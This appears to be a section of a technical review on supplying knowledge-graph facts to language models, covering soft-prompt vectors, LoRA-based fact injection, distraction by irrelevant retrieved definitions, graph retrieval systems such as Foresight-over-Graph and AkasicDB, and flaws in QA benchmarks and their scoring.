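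For vectors, *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting* (2026) provides the control missing from the ALIGNed-LLM experiments. It examines systems that give the model a graph both as projected vectors and as text. In one test, accuracy was 76.4% with the correct vectors, 77.4% with vectors from another graph, and 76.5% after rewiring the graph's links. Removing the text lowered accuracy to 64.4%, and swapping the vectors still made no difference.

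The model still needed some vector there, but training had apparently not taught it to use what the vector contained. On questions about scene graphs, which describe the objects in a picture, accuracy was 81% with either the correct vector or an average one, but 11% with zeros. This doesn't apply to every such system, since KoRe improved answers about entities it had never seen.

Storing facts in a model's weights also tends to work less well than supplying them as text. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested Llama 3.2 1B with passages instead of graphs. The average score was 22.0 without the passages, 25.6 with them trained into added weights, 28.0 with them in the prompt and 30.6 with both. So training facts into weights may be more useful as an addition to lookup than as a replacement. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*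 (2025) also reports that models do substantially worse with trained-in facts than with the right text in the prompt.

Pulici and colleagues gave each of 150 films its own small set of LoRA weights. On facts with a single answer, such as the director, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 0.7% to 25.0% correct without being given the facts as text. The weights for one film take up about 11 million bytes, compared with 188 bytes for the same facts as text. A million entities would need about 11 terabytes. The weights for a similar film didn't help, so the system also needs a program to identify the right film. Pulici and colleagues recommend ordinary lookup for graphs that change often.

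### When lookup hurts

Irrelevant facts in the prompt can distract a model. Labre (2026) studied this in *Ontology-Guided Neuro-Symbolic Inference* using OpenMath, an ontology that defines mathematical operations and their properties, such as the fact that the order of the numbers doesn't affect their greatest common divisor. A program searched for definitions related to each of 500 competition problems, scored their relevance from 0 to 1 and added them to the prompt.

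Only 24.2% of the problems had a definition that scored at least 0.5, and 65.8% had none above 0.2. With one attempt per problem, the three models responded differently:

- Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, improved at every relevance threshold.
- Gemma 2 9B did slightly worse with all the definitions and better with only the most relevant ones.
- Gemma 2 2B did worse throughout, and the loss grew as the definitions became more relevant.

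Labre concludes that good retrieval helps and bad retrieval harms, provided the model is large enough to use the definitions. With up to five attempts per problem, all three models benefited from unfiltered definitions. But that measure counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, and a user who doesn't already know the answer wouldn't know which attempt to trust.

The conclusion is plausible, but many of the differences amount to only a few problems. On the hardest problems, Qwen's gain of 3.7 points is five problems out of 134, and Gemma 2 9B's loss of 3.0 points is four. The largest gain, 33.3 points in geometry, can be only one or two problems, because at most six geometry problems had a definition scoring at least 0.5. An 11.1-point loss in number theory is one problem out of nine.

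### Recent lookup systems

Foresight-over-Graph is designed to avoid discarding useful facts too early. A trained scoring program follows chains of up to three links from the entities in the question, dropping only the triples with very low scores. It then passes information from the far end of each chain back to the near end and scores the remaining triples again. The language model receives only the best triples, saves the useful ones and writes new sub-questions if it needs more facts.

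On the two usual Freebase tests, its results compare as follows:

| System | WebQSP, hit | WebQSP, F1 | CWQ, hit | CWQ, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without a graph | 66.1 | 53.0 | 47.0 | 42.7 |
| ToG, GPT-4 | 82.6 | 36.4 | 69.5 | 31.8 |
| PoG, GPT-4 | 87.3 | – | 75.0 | – |
| Foresight-over-Graph, GPT-4 | 91.3 | 79.6 | 87.4 | 68.5 |
| Foresight-over-Graph, GPT-4o | 91.6 | 81.3 | 87.0 | 71.3 |

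The paper's reported gain of 16.58% on CWQ is relative to PoG's hit rate with GPT-4. The absolute gain is 12.4 points, which is still large. Without passing information back, the share of CWQ questions with a correct top answer fell from 80.2% to 68.4%. The system needs only 2.8 model calls per CWQ question. The language model needs no retraining, but the scoring program was trained on questions with known paths through the graph. The paper leaves medical and legal graphs to future work.

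*AkasicDB* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), from the Korean university KAIST and the company GraphAI, describes a database that can search text vectors, graph links and tables in a single query. For example, it can follow links between entities, keep only documents from a chosen period and rank these by similarity to the question. Separate databases would each have to return extra results to allow for those the others reject.

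The combined search took 0.6 to 0.9 seconds on four collections. The fastest alternative took two to five times as long, and the slowest took up to 21.3 seconds. The evidence on answer quality is much weaker. A language model compared answers written by GPT-4.1 mini and rated those based on the combined search better than those based on plain vector search 52–64% of the time.

DigitalToday's *KAIST develops integrated DB to cut AI hallucinations boosts accuracy 78 percent* reports a 78% gain in accuracy, but Lee and colleagues don't report accuracy. The figure probably comes from dividing the best result, 64%, by the 36% for vector search, which gives 1.78. An answer to the paper's example question, what skills new beekeepers need, can be more useful without containing fewer false statements.

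### What do the scores measure?

Many of these results depend on faulty tests. Zhang and colleagues checked more than 1,000 questions from 16 benchmarks by hand and judged only 52% of the WebQSP sample and 49.3% of the CWQ sample correct. WebQSP, for example, gives "2005" as the answer to where Andy Murray started playing tennis and lists Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, as Peru's current president. They judged only 20% of a sample of 60 questions correct for MetaQA, the source of the review's 320% gain.

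If about half of CWQ is faulty, a system with a hit rate of 87% must have scored hits on many faulty questions. Some of those hits will be true answers from an incomplete list of expected answers. Others may be errors or outdated facts that the system copied from Freebase, the same graph that supplied those expected answers. Freebase closed in 2016, so a system can score a point for repeating an old fact and lose one for giving the current answer.

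Models may also have memorised the facts. GPT-4o answered 90.4% of FreebaseQA correctly without a graph, which leaves little room for a graph to help. *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs* replaced Wikidata's identifiers with anonymous ones in the prompt, yet several models still wrote the real identifiers in their queries.

*SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs* (2025) treats this as a strong sign of memorisation. A system can therefore appear to use the graph when it is partly answering from memory.

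Exact-match scoring also causes problems because it rejects "Australian dollar" when the expected answer is "AUD". On Zhang and colleagues' own questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 45.3% to 54.2% when a language model scored the answers and accepted equivalent ones. That 8.9-point difference is larger than the gain from any of the graph systems built on GPT-4o.

Hit rate has the opposite fault, because it counts a response as correct if it contains one right answer, even among many wrong ones. ToG had a higher hit rate on WebQSP than GPT-4o without a graph but a much lower F1, so it must have given many wrong answers or left out many correct ones.

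Like the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticised, neither measure distinguishes a false answer from "I don't know", so most of these benchmarks measure hallucination only indirectly.

### Which findings apply to the strongest models?

Most injection studies use open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, because researchers need access to the model's internals. None of the direct comparisons above tests injection in one of the strongest models of late 2026, and the gains may not be the same size in those models.

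The guarantee from constrained decoding should also hold for stronger models, because it doesn't depend on how capable the model is. But most of the strongest models are closed, and their interfaces support only simple constraints.

Better models will probably also still need to be given private facts, such as an ownership stake that was absent from their training data. Supplying public facts helps less as models improve. On Zhang and colleagues' questions, the right triples raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy by 61 points and GPT-4o's by 31. In the UniProt test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did equally well with or without an ontology in its prompt.

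Irrelevant facts may do less harm to strong models. Labre's models had at most 9 billion parameters. In Canedo's experiment, GPT-5 did slightly better with the wrong triples than with none, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did much worse, so irrelevant facts can still hurt newer models.

Even much stronger models still have difficulty reading large graphs. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tests reasoning over real graphs in long prompts. In one set of results, overall scores ranged from 40% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 77% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58%. Newer models may do better, but these results are a good reason to put only the relevant triples in the prompt instead of a large graph.
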